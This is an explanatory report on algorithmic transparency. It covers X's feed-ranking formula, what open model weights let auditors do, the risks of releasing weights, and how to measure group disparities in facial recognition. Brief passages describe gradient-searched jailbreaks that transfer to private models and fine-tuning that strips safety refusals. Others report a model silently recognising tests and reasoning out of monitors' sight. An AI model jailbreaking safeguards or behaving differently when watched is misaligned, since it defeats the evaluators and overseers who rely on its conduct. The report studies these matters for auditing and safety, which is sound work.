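| Action | Coefficient | Viewer A: probability | Viewer A: contribution | Viewer B: probability | Viewer B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.050 | 4% | +0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | +0.050 | 2% | +0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.1% | −0.234 |
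| Score | | | 0.088 | | −0.114 |

Viewer B is twice as likely as Viewer A to reply, perhaps to argue, but a one-in-a-thousand chance that Viewer B will report the post outweighs everything else. The post will rank near the bottom for Viewer B, even if nobody has reported or seen it, but may do well for Viewer A.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Readers of the August code divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that a single report cancels out 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk wrote in an X thread, *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, "One report can destroy your entire post." X added an explanation to the code the next day.

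The software multiplies each coefficient (0.5 for a like, −234 for a report) by the probability that one particular viewer will take that action. It does not count the likes and reports a post has already received. X's explanation, as Antipov relates it, is that the predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. The report coefficient is 468 times larger in magnitude, so on average reports subtract less than half of what likes add (468 ÷ 1,000 = 0.468). With a small coefficient, reports would hardly affect the ranking.

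An actual report can still matter indirectly. According to comments in X's code, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts for ranking only if that person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have less effect than it hopes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, cautions that mass reports might still influence later training or X's moderation, neither of which the formula covers.

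X's 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities to score posts. Specialists get this wrong too, as when Lazzaroni told Engadget that the 2023 system had scored posts by how many likes and replies they received, and that prediction was new.

The coefficients also don't clearly show what X values, because they partly make up for how rare an action is. The 20 for copying a link may mean that X values this kind of sharing highly, or that people seldom do it. To tell which, a reader would need the typical probability of each action. Comparing the lists from different years is also risky, because a new model may produce different probabilities. One clear change is that X now rewards posts for the time it expects a viewer to spend on them, adding 0.004 per second. Narayanan had been glad to find no such reward in 2023.

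### Rules that people still set by hand

The August code still contains many numbers that people at X chose, though X may have removed "most heuristics". *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several. If the feed has several posts by one author, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. When two people follow each other, the reply coefficient for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. Viewer A's score of 0.088 assumes an original post by someone A follows. The same predictions would give 0.066 if the author were a stranger and 0.238 if A and the author followed each other.

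X hides posts separately from ranking them, and it is stricter with posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Its software may therefore drop a post from the feeds of everyone who doesn't follow the author, while followers still see and like it. People who suspected a "shadow ban" often described this pattern. X also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where some users can download a summary of the labels that limited the visibility of their account or posts in the past month. That file is probably more useful than the code to someone who has lost their audience.

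Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* found further policy choices in the code that handles coordinated spam in replies. An LLM proposes suspect replies, and ordinary code then applies several checks before setting a reply's score to zero and labelling it. The system does not examine replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also exempts accounts with a high internal reputation score and accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and officials. X's announcement of the release did not mention these exemptions. Reading code reveals such rules well, while a tester without the code would have had to guess that the follower threshold existed before looking for it.

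### What X still withheld

The August release supplied much of what Bekavac and Mayer had found missing. Their audit covers the older repository and the new feed is a rewrite, so the gaps don't match exactly. The largest gap it closed was the missing ranking coefficients. The settings that turn components on and off are also much clearer, though some still depend on which experiment X has placed a user in. The 2025 code gave only Phoenix's name and a list of its outputs, but the new release includes its training code and a small trained version.

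X still has not published the weights of the model that ranks the real feed. In its documentation, X describes the production model as larger than the published one, with more layers, but does not specify how much larger. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker themselves outside the company. They can run the small version, but nobody outside X knows how often it agrees with the production model, and X has not published the real training data that would let them build a closer copy. The release still fails the test Musk set in 2023, which was whether an outsider could predict what X will probably show to users.

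X also withheld the prompts for the LLM that looks for spam, explaining in the code that it did so "to reduce gameability". Onyx Digital Intelligence does not object to the LLM's role, since ordinary code makes the final decision, but the instructions that start the process remain secret. The fear of gaming is more reasonable here than it was with BOSCO, because spammers can easily reword a reply without making it less of a nuisance. Yet X published the follower threshold and the exemptions, which also tell spammers what this system won't check, so it is hard to see why it could not show the prompts to researchers under a duty of confidence.

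### A study built on the published formula

In September 2026, outside researchers Li and Gao also used the releases to rebuild the 2023 ranking system and test whether its formula helps unreliable news spread (*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, 2026). They focused on how the formula adds up the weighted chances of different reactions. Under the 2023 coefficients, a 27% chance of a like adds as much to a post's score as a 1% chance of a reply (0.5 × 0.27 = 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.135). A post can therefore score highly on quick reactions alone, even if the model predicts that nobody will write anything.

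Li and Gao studied about 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labeled 2.2% of the posts by the reliability of the websites those posts linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sites and 46% with posts linking to reliable ones. They trained their own ranking model on the data, simulated how posts would spread under X's formula, and then changed only the formula.

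Changing the coefficients barely changed the gap between unreliable and reliable sources, or made it worse. In the simulation, a gate that holds a post's score down until the model predicts enough replies and quotations moved exposure away from unreliable sources without reducing overall engagement. If that is right, critics who argue over whether a reply should count 13.5 or 5 are focusing on the wrong part of the formula.

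Li and Gao simulated X's feed with a different ranking model, which used 18 facts about each post and its author where X's used several thousand. They also had to choose a coefficient for quotations because the 2023 list had none. They checked the simulation against a sample of 18,884 labelled posts, in which posts linking to unreliable sites received 20.6% of the views, compared with 22.1% in the simulation. The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Unreliable sources did better under X's formula than they would have under one that required some sign of thought. But posts linking to unreliable sites still had only about a third as many views on average as the others, so X was not showing people more unreliable news than reliable news.

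Li and Gao could ask this question because Twitter had published the structure of the formula and a list of coefficients. They did not need the weights, because they were comparing formulas and could use any reasonable model for all of them. Someone who wants to know whether X's own model favours a party or penalises a dialect cannot substitute another model.

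## What can outsiders learn from a model's weights, and what does releasing them risk?

If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model and study it for as long as they like. An outsider who suspects that the model penalises a dialect can then test it directly instead of finding a substitute.

### A model that stays the same

A company that hosts a model can change it at any time, and once it withdraws the old version, outsiders can no longer check earlier findings about it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. They could compare the two only because OpenAI still offered both.

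Downloaded weights don't change, so other researchers can put the same 5,000 questions to the same model years later. An LLM's software picks words partly at random, but researchers who run it themselves can make those choices repeatable and get nearly the same answers.

Outsiders who have the weights can also test the model apart from whatever the company has built around it. As Casper and colleagues point out, a chatbot may include filters that block certain questions or answers, and a tester with black-box access can't study these separately from the model. A refusal could come from either. But the public uses the whole product, and a filter may catch a fault that a test of the bare model finds. Cen and Alur defend black-box tests partly for this reason.

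### Searching for failures

Much of Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access is that it makes faults easier to find. The lender's model from the start of this report is small enough to show why. With the weights, an examiner can calculate how a small change in any answer would affect the score:

change in score per unit of an answer ≈ score × (1 − score) × that answer's weight

For the applicant who scored 0.63, score × (1 − score) is about 0.23. One more year in her job would add about 0.07 to her score (0.23 × 0.3), and reducing her debts by a tenth of her income would add about 0.05 (0.23 × 2.0 × 0.1). Without the weights, the examiner would have to submit altered applications and see how the score changed.

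Mathematicians call this set of rates a gradient. Software can calculate one for an LLM and use it to find which changes to a question would push the model towards an answer it is supposed to refuse. Words can't change by small amounts as numbers can, so for text the gradient only narrows the search. The search still finds inputs that no human tester would think of, including strings of characters that look like nonsense. The weights of one model can also expose weaknesses in its competitors. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were private, were found by searching for attacks on an openly available model and then trying them on the private ones.

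Even a better search can't prove that an LLM has no faults, but it does make a failure to find any more reassuring.

### Testing what further training brings out

Developers train LLMs on huge amounts of internet text, and the models learn some things the developers don't want them to. Later training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but may leave the underlying ability in place. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid an LLM's safety training.

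An examiner who can fine-tune a model can find out whether a dangerous ability is missing or only hidden, whereas a black-box tester may see the same refusal in both cases. Developers have the most reason to run this fine-tuning test before they publish a model's weights, because everyone who downloads the weights will be able to fine-tune the model too.

### Reading a model's internal activity

An LLM computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it answers a question. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent.

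Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of pandering. With access to the activations, the auditor can also train a small classifier, known as a probe, to guess from them whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative. If the probe does no better than chance, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the auditor would still have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the answers change to learn whether the model uses it.

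Such methods can also find patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard statistical methods of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that probes and other popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. An auditor who says that a model "represents" a user's ethnicity should at least show that the same method does not find this in an untrained copy.

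Since Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, researchers have found ways to turn activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of an LLM as a pair. The first copy writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A good reconstruction means that the description contained a lot of information. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic staff used the method to find cases where the activations indicated that the model had recognised a test, although nothing it wrote revealed this. A tester who reads only the answers could mistake good behaviour during tests for good behaviour in general.

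The descriptions also included facts about users, such as their gender or occupation, that they had not stated but the model could infer from context. This could help someone who suspects unequal treatment by showing that the model had the information needed to treat people differently. The method rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means. They have released trained versions for popular open models.

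Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, did something similar with a tool that identifies the concepts a model represents midway through its computation. They published the code and a demonstration on Qwen 3.6, one of Alibaba's models. Anyone can now use these tools on an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's help to use them on a private one.

### How far interpretability has come

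Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models into understandable parts and explain fully how the parts produce behaviour. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining models completely has proved difficult. Translating their activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses it for some of its monitoring of deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

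Part of the reason for the change is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to look for problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Casper and colleagues' case for looking inside models is therefore stronger than when they made it, though the methods for doing so are still unreliable.

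Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where researchers can measure their progress.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, in models with up to trillions of weights, but calls this a working hypothesis. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis is right, an auditor who knows what each neuron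 responds to must still work out what the neurons do together when the model assesses a job applicant.

For now, someone with an LLM's weights can find good leads on what causes a problem and test them by experiment, but nobody can read the weights the way Nathaniel Adams read the code of New York's DNA program and point to the exact cause.

### What the weights leave out

In *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Wolfe calls weights "only a shallow snapshot" of how a developer trained a model. The weights contain no list of the training data. At best, a researcher can get the model to repeat some passages it has memorised.

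In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues gave extra training to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1, so most of the improvement seemed unrelated to whether the rewarded answers were correct. Random rewards did little for models from other developers. Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test during training. When they gave it the first 60% of each question, it completed more than half of the questions word for word, but none from a newer test. This is good circumstantial evidence that Qwen had seen the test, but outsiders could not check by searching the training data, because Alibaba had not released it.

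Examiners also can't learn a developer's intent from the weights. If a model rates women's job applications lower than men's, its developer may have wanted that, ignored a warning, or never checked. The weights could be identical in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, an examiner needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, such as internal test results and records of why the developer chose one design over another.

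Finally, the weights don't show what people do with the model. The same file can write poems or rank job applicants, and a company that uses it can add instructions and filters that change the results. Releasing the weights can even make use harder to observe, since people run copies on their own computers and the developer has no record of what they ask. Someone who wants to know how a model affects different groups must study the places that use it. (Whether a company's hosted service runs the weights it published is yet another matter.)

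### The case for releasing everything

The non-profit Ai2 thinks scientists need far more than weights. Its *More than open* describes access to the training data as "a must have for understanding model behavior". A researcher with only the weights can establish that a model favours one group, but needs to see the training data to learn why.

Ai2 acted on this with its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, which have 7 billion or 32 billion weights. It also released all of Dolma 3, the 5.9 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) it trained them on (Ai2, 2025). Interconnects' *Olmo 3* says the release also included the training code, the logs and intermediate versions of each model. Ai2 argues that people can use all this to trace a model's reasoning back to the data and training decisions that produced it.

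A researcher could search Dolma 3 for the questions in a mathematics test. The same kind of search would have settled the argument about Qwen. They could also compare intermediate versions of the model to find out when in training a bias appeared. The best evidence of a cause would come from removing some of the data, retraining a small model and seeing whether the bias went away. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool, which finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer, is quicker but gives weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the same thing from differently worded documents.

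Open data has led to discoveries that weights alone would not have allowed. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful material and child sexual abuse content in widely used public datasets, where others had overlooked it. These cases support Ai2's argument, but they also show that publishing a dataset can distribute material that nobody should have.

The weakness of Ai2's case is that its models are much smaller than some others. Kimi K3, whose weights have been released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly 90 times as many as the largest Olmo 3. A discovery about how Olmo 3 learned a prejudice may not hold for a model that big, trained on other data. Fully open models are excellent for learning how LLMs work in general, but an applicant can't use them to find out what happened inside the private model that assessed her.

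### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the accepted definition of open-source software since the 1990s, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use an AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system.

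The definition is less strict about data. It requires enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Developers must describe all the training data and say where to get any that is publicly available or for sale, but they can withhold data they have no right to share. The initiative was thinking of cases such as medical records, which a hospital may use to train a model but must not publish. Critics replied that people can't fully study or reproduce a model without its data, which is close to Ai2's view.

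Both are reasonable for different purposes. A definition that required all the data would exclude nearly every medical model, even if its developer wanted to be open. But a developer's description of the data is least useful to someone who suspects the developer is wrong about what the data contain.

Most models called "open source" fail even the looser test. A model fails if its developer publishes the weights without the training code, or under a licence that limits their use. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3 with a restrictive licence, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

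### Do open-weight developers tell the public more?

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Wan et al.) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each based on whether a company adequately discloses a particular piece of information. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as the sources of its data and the computing power used. Others cover the model itself and what happens after release, including how people use it.

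The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. But they found clear cases of companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and the French company Mistral's by 37.

Developers with open flagship models did better on average. From the group averages that Wan and colleagues report, the five open developers come to about 50 points and the other eight companies to about 35. But the open developers are really two groups:

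| Companies | Flagship model's weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and AI21 Labs | Open | 81 |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Open | 30 |
| The other eight | Private | about 35 |

IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole advantage in disclosure that companies with open weights have over those with private weights. Both sell mainly to businesses, and their scores may have more to do with those customers than with openness. Writer also sells mainly to businesses, and it scored well while keeping its weights private. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most influential open models, disclosed less than the average company that keeps its weights private.

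Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, while the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. A low score can therefore mean that a company didn't bother to gather its disclosures, though the public is no better informed in that case.

The companies revealed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects this has. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports, which researchers also could not find out about Qwen. The index counts only disclosures, so a company could score 100 with a model that harms people, as long as it disclosed the harm.

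### What a developer cannot take back

A company that finds a serious fault in a hosted model can fix or withdraw the model for everyone, and it can suspend users who do harm. Once it publishes the weights, it has no such control over the copies that other people hold. It can release a corrected version, but the people it most wants to stop will keep the old one.

Releasing the weights also makes safeguards easier to remove. Criminals can use fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues recommend to auditors, to remove the refusals that a developer trained into the model. Filters that run on the developer's computers aren't included in the download.

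The third problem is memorised text, which affects people who have never used the model. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data, some with people's contact details. ChatGPT's weights were private, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent such leaks. But OpenAI could block the method once it knew about it, while every copy of a published model will keep repeating the personal details it memorised.

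It is less clear how much personal data today's open models would reveal. One automated scan in AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, tested whether Moonshot's older Kimi K2 would reproduce details from books. The model avoided doing so in only 76 of 256 attempts. But a model is far more likely to memorise famous novels, which appear all over the internet, than a private person's address that appears once.

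### Marginal risk

None of this means that every release of weights makes the world more dangerous. A model might give people only what they could already get from a search engine or another model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

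The second term takes the most work to estimate because it depends on what tools people already have, how well existing defences cope with them, and how easily defenders could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on misuse often left it out, measuring what a model could do but not what people could already do without it.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much depends on the comparison. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training while trying to keep its general coding skills. It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports. Moonshot then tested how often the model could exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. It succeeded in 81% of tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi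 K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of other models on the same test:

| Model compared with K3.1 Pro | Its score | K3.1 Pro's 81% is |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous open model | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its training | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |

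Someone who could already use DeepSeek's model gains nothing from K3.1 Pro on this test, so the marginal risk is close to zero by that comparison, but it is large compared with what Moonshot itself had released before. Filtering raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only a small part of its improvement over K3. Presumably most of that improvement came from better coding in general, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering is still harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because someone who wants to restore the missing skill has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

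If releases are compared with competitors' models, Moonshot and DeepSeek can each justify a new release by pointing to the other's. Each release may add little to what was available the day before, while the total keeps growing. Over a year or more, the better comparison is with a world in which none of these companies had published such weights.

### What happened after the weights came out

In July, government testers found a wide gap between open and private models. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall in a UK and US assessment, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

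K3.1 Pro largely caught up with the American models of that summer. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested it on simulated corporate networks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, and it did so even after Moonshot's filtering. It refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't need to remove any safeguards. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

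Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos and monitors their requests, so most criminals could not have relied on it. How much K3.1 Pro helps them depends on what they could already do with other open models or whatever access they can steal, so its marginal risk is higher than a comparison with the best private models would suggest.

In July AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind private ones in this field, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If one company keeps its weights private, another will probably publish something comparable within the year. Keeping them private would then only delay the harm, but defenders can use those months to repair software. AISI also recognises the benefits of open weights, including safety research and the ability to run a model privately. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports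 that AISI sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in open models' growing ability to hack.

Even evidence from real attacks would be hard to interpret. If investigators found that a gang had used an open model to break into several companies, they still would not know how many of the break-ins the gang could have managed without that model, since it might have used a hosted model or older tools instead. But if the open model made each attack cheaper, the gang could try more targets and do more damage in total, even without any new technique.

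The marginal risk of open weights helping hackers is probably real and growing, but nobody has measured it well. Not every model carries this risk. The lender's four weights wouldn't help anyone break into a computer, and the only serious objections to publishing them are that they are a trade secret and that applicants could game the model.

### Inspection without publication

When publishing a model's weights would be dangerous, vetted examiners can inspect them confidentially. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. They also describe a remote method in which the developer gives auditors full access to mock versions of the model and its data, the auditors use these to write tests, and the developer runs the tests on the real versions.

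Remote access needs careful design because some measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights without seeing them directly, while a small sample of the weights would reveal very little. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to an auditor's request. They also warn that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it.

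Controlled inspection lets an examiner answer almost any question they could answer with published weights, provided they think to ask it and the developer cooperates. Publishing the weights makes the developer's cooperation unnecessary. A graduate student who suspects that Qwen has memorised a test, or that it gives worse advice to people who write in a dialect, can investigate right away without asking Alibaba.

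## How can differences in output between groups of users be measured?

A researcher can find out whether a system treats groups differently without seeing its code or weights. The researcher can run the system on cases with known answers and count its mistakes for each group, or send it pairs of inputs that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated background. The operator's staff can also analyse what the system returned to real users. With any of these methods, the same results can look harmless or alarming depending on which numbers the researcher compares.

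### Expressing a gap as a number

The lender from the start of this report approves 60% of applicants over thirty and 45% of younger ones. Two simple measures describe that gap:

difference in rates = one group's rate − the other group's rate

impact ratio = a group's rate of favourable outcomes / the rate of the best-treated group

The difference is 15 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.75 (45 / 60). US employment regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, and they look more closely at any selection process with a lower ratio.

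Neither measure takes account of whether the applicants would have repaid. Error rates do:

false positive rate = people wrongly predicted to repay / all people who would not repay

false negative rate = people wrongly predicted not to repay / all people who would repay

Suppose 1,000 people in each age group apply for a loan, and we know whether each would have repaid it. The figures are invented to fit the lender's approval rates.

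| | Over thirty | Thirty and under |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 700 | 600 |
| Would repay, but refused | 140 | 200 |
| Would not repay | 300 | 400 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 40 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 33.3% |

The lender is about equally likely to approve a bad risk in either group. But it turns away a third of the younger people who would have repaid, compared with a fifth of the older ones. If the gap in approval rates had come entirely from younger people repaying less often, the two false negative rates would have been much closer. (A system can seldom equalise all these measures at once.)

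A real lender could not fill in this table for the people it refused, because error rates can be calculated only when someone knows the truth independently of the system's decision.

### Gender Shades

Facial analysis suits this kind of test because the tester can know who is in each photograph. In 2018, several companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a product could do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a good overall score.

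For the 2018 paper "Gender Shades", Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, a set more balanced by gender and skin type than earlier ones. They labelled each face by gender and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use. They then ran all the photographs through gender-classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and counted the errors separately for each group. This required only black-box access, though assembling and labelling the photographs took a lot of work.

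IBM's product was wrong about 12.1% of all the faces. Its error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. A report that broke the results down only by gender and by skin type separately would not have shown the highest error rate.

All three companies released new versions within months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17% at IBM, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group. This is fairly good evidence that publishing the results pushed the named companies to act, since Amazon could also have used any general improvement in the technology.

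### Police searches in the United Kingdom

British police have used facial recognition since 2014 to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera. The software scores its similarity to each stored photograph and returns the best matches that meet a threshold score. Officers then decide whether any of the matches shows the person in the picture.

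In December 2025 the government published a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the test and describes it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and through agencies for actors and extras. It mixed their reference photographs into about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

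The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose reference photograph was in the database, to see how often the software missed them. It ran another 3,914 with the volunteer's own photograph left out, so that any match was false. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it was extremely accurate for every group. The differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold:

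| Threshold | Error | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | False match | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.8 | Missed match | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | False match | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | Missed match | 2.1% | 13.1% | 8.7% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black people were far more likely to produce a false match than searches for White people, and the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women against 0.4% for Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software then missed many more people, and it missed Black people most often. The threshold is a configuration value, so knowing which of these gaps exists in practice requires knowing what setting the police use.

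A false match mainly harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database, because that person may become a suspect. To estimate who would be wrongly matched, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its results to reflect who police arrest. On the arrest figures it used, Black people would be the subject of about 10% of searches but make up 25% of the people wrongly returned as the best match at a threshold of 0.7. White people would be the subject of 82% of searches and make up 43% of this group. Black women have the highest error rate but would make up only 9% of it, because police arrest few of them. Error rates alone therefore don't measure how harm is distributed between groups, which also depends on how people use the system.

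The volunteers' photographs were also mostly clear and well posed, unlike much security footage. The laboratory did not test how well officers catch the software's mistakes.

### What the police did with the results

The public learned of the bias in police facial recognition long after officials did. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women and differences between racial groups. Police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The news site DESIblitz reports that police leaders learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024.

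The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, then reversed the change a month later because forces complained of losing leads. Liberty Investigates found that the share of searches returning a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The complaint had a real basis, since the laboratory's figures show more missed matches at higher thresholds. But many of the lost leads must have been false matches, and the police had published no figures that would have let anyone else weigh the missed matches against the false ones.

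In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the data protection regulator about this, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The government decided to replace the software with another company's, Idemia. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the laboratory also tested the new software and found settings that combine high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation in performance". The Home Office planned further tests for early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how police use the technology, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial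 recognition checks fail minorities*.

### How many people a comparison needs

"No significant variation" can mean that a system treats groups alike, or that the test was too small to reveal a difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software returned false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for White people. The National Physical Laboratory judged this variation too small to be statistically significant. It defines a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not significant. The same software would therefore have been more likely to pass a test with fewer volunteers.

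The number of people a fair test needs depends on the size of the gap. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, a tester needs approximately:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (80% power). These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard bell curve, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

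Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice to 12% of one group and 10% of another. To detect this difference, a tester needs 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.09) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people in each group. If each group makes up 2% of users, a random sample must contain about 190,000 users to include that many from each. Comparing one such group with all other users requires fewer people, because the sample will include so many other users that their rate is known almost exactly. The tester then needs only about 2,000 members of the small group, or a sample of about 100,000 users.

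Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. To tell a rate of 11% from one of 10%, the tester needs nearly 15,000 people per group, but a few dozen photographs per group would have exposed the gap between error rates of 34.7% and 0.3% in IBM's product. A small study that finds no gap may therefore have missed a moderate one.

Ten photographs of one person also count for much less than photographs of ten people, since software that gets a face wrong once will probably get it wrong again. The police test included only 60 Black women. The 9.9% rate of false matches has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. Testers who compare many groups will find some gaps by chance. If they make 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences exist, they should expect one false positive.

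### Changing one detail at a time

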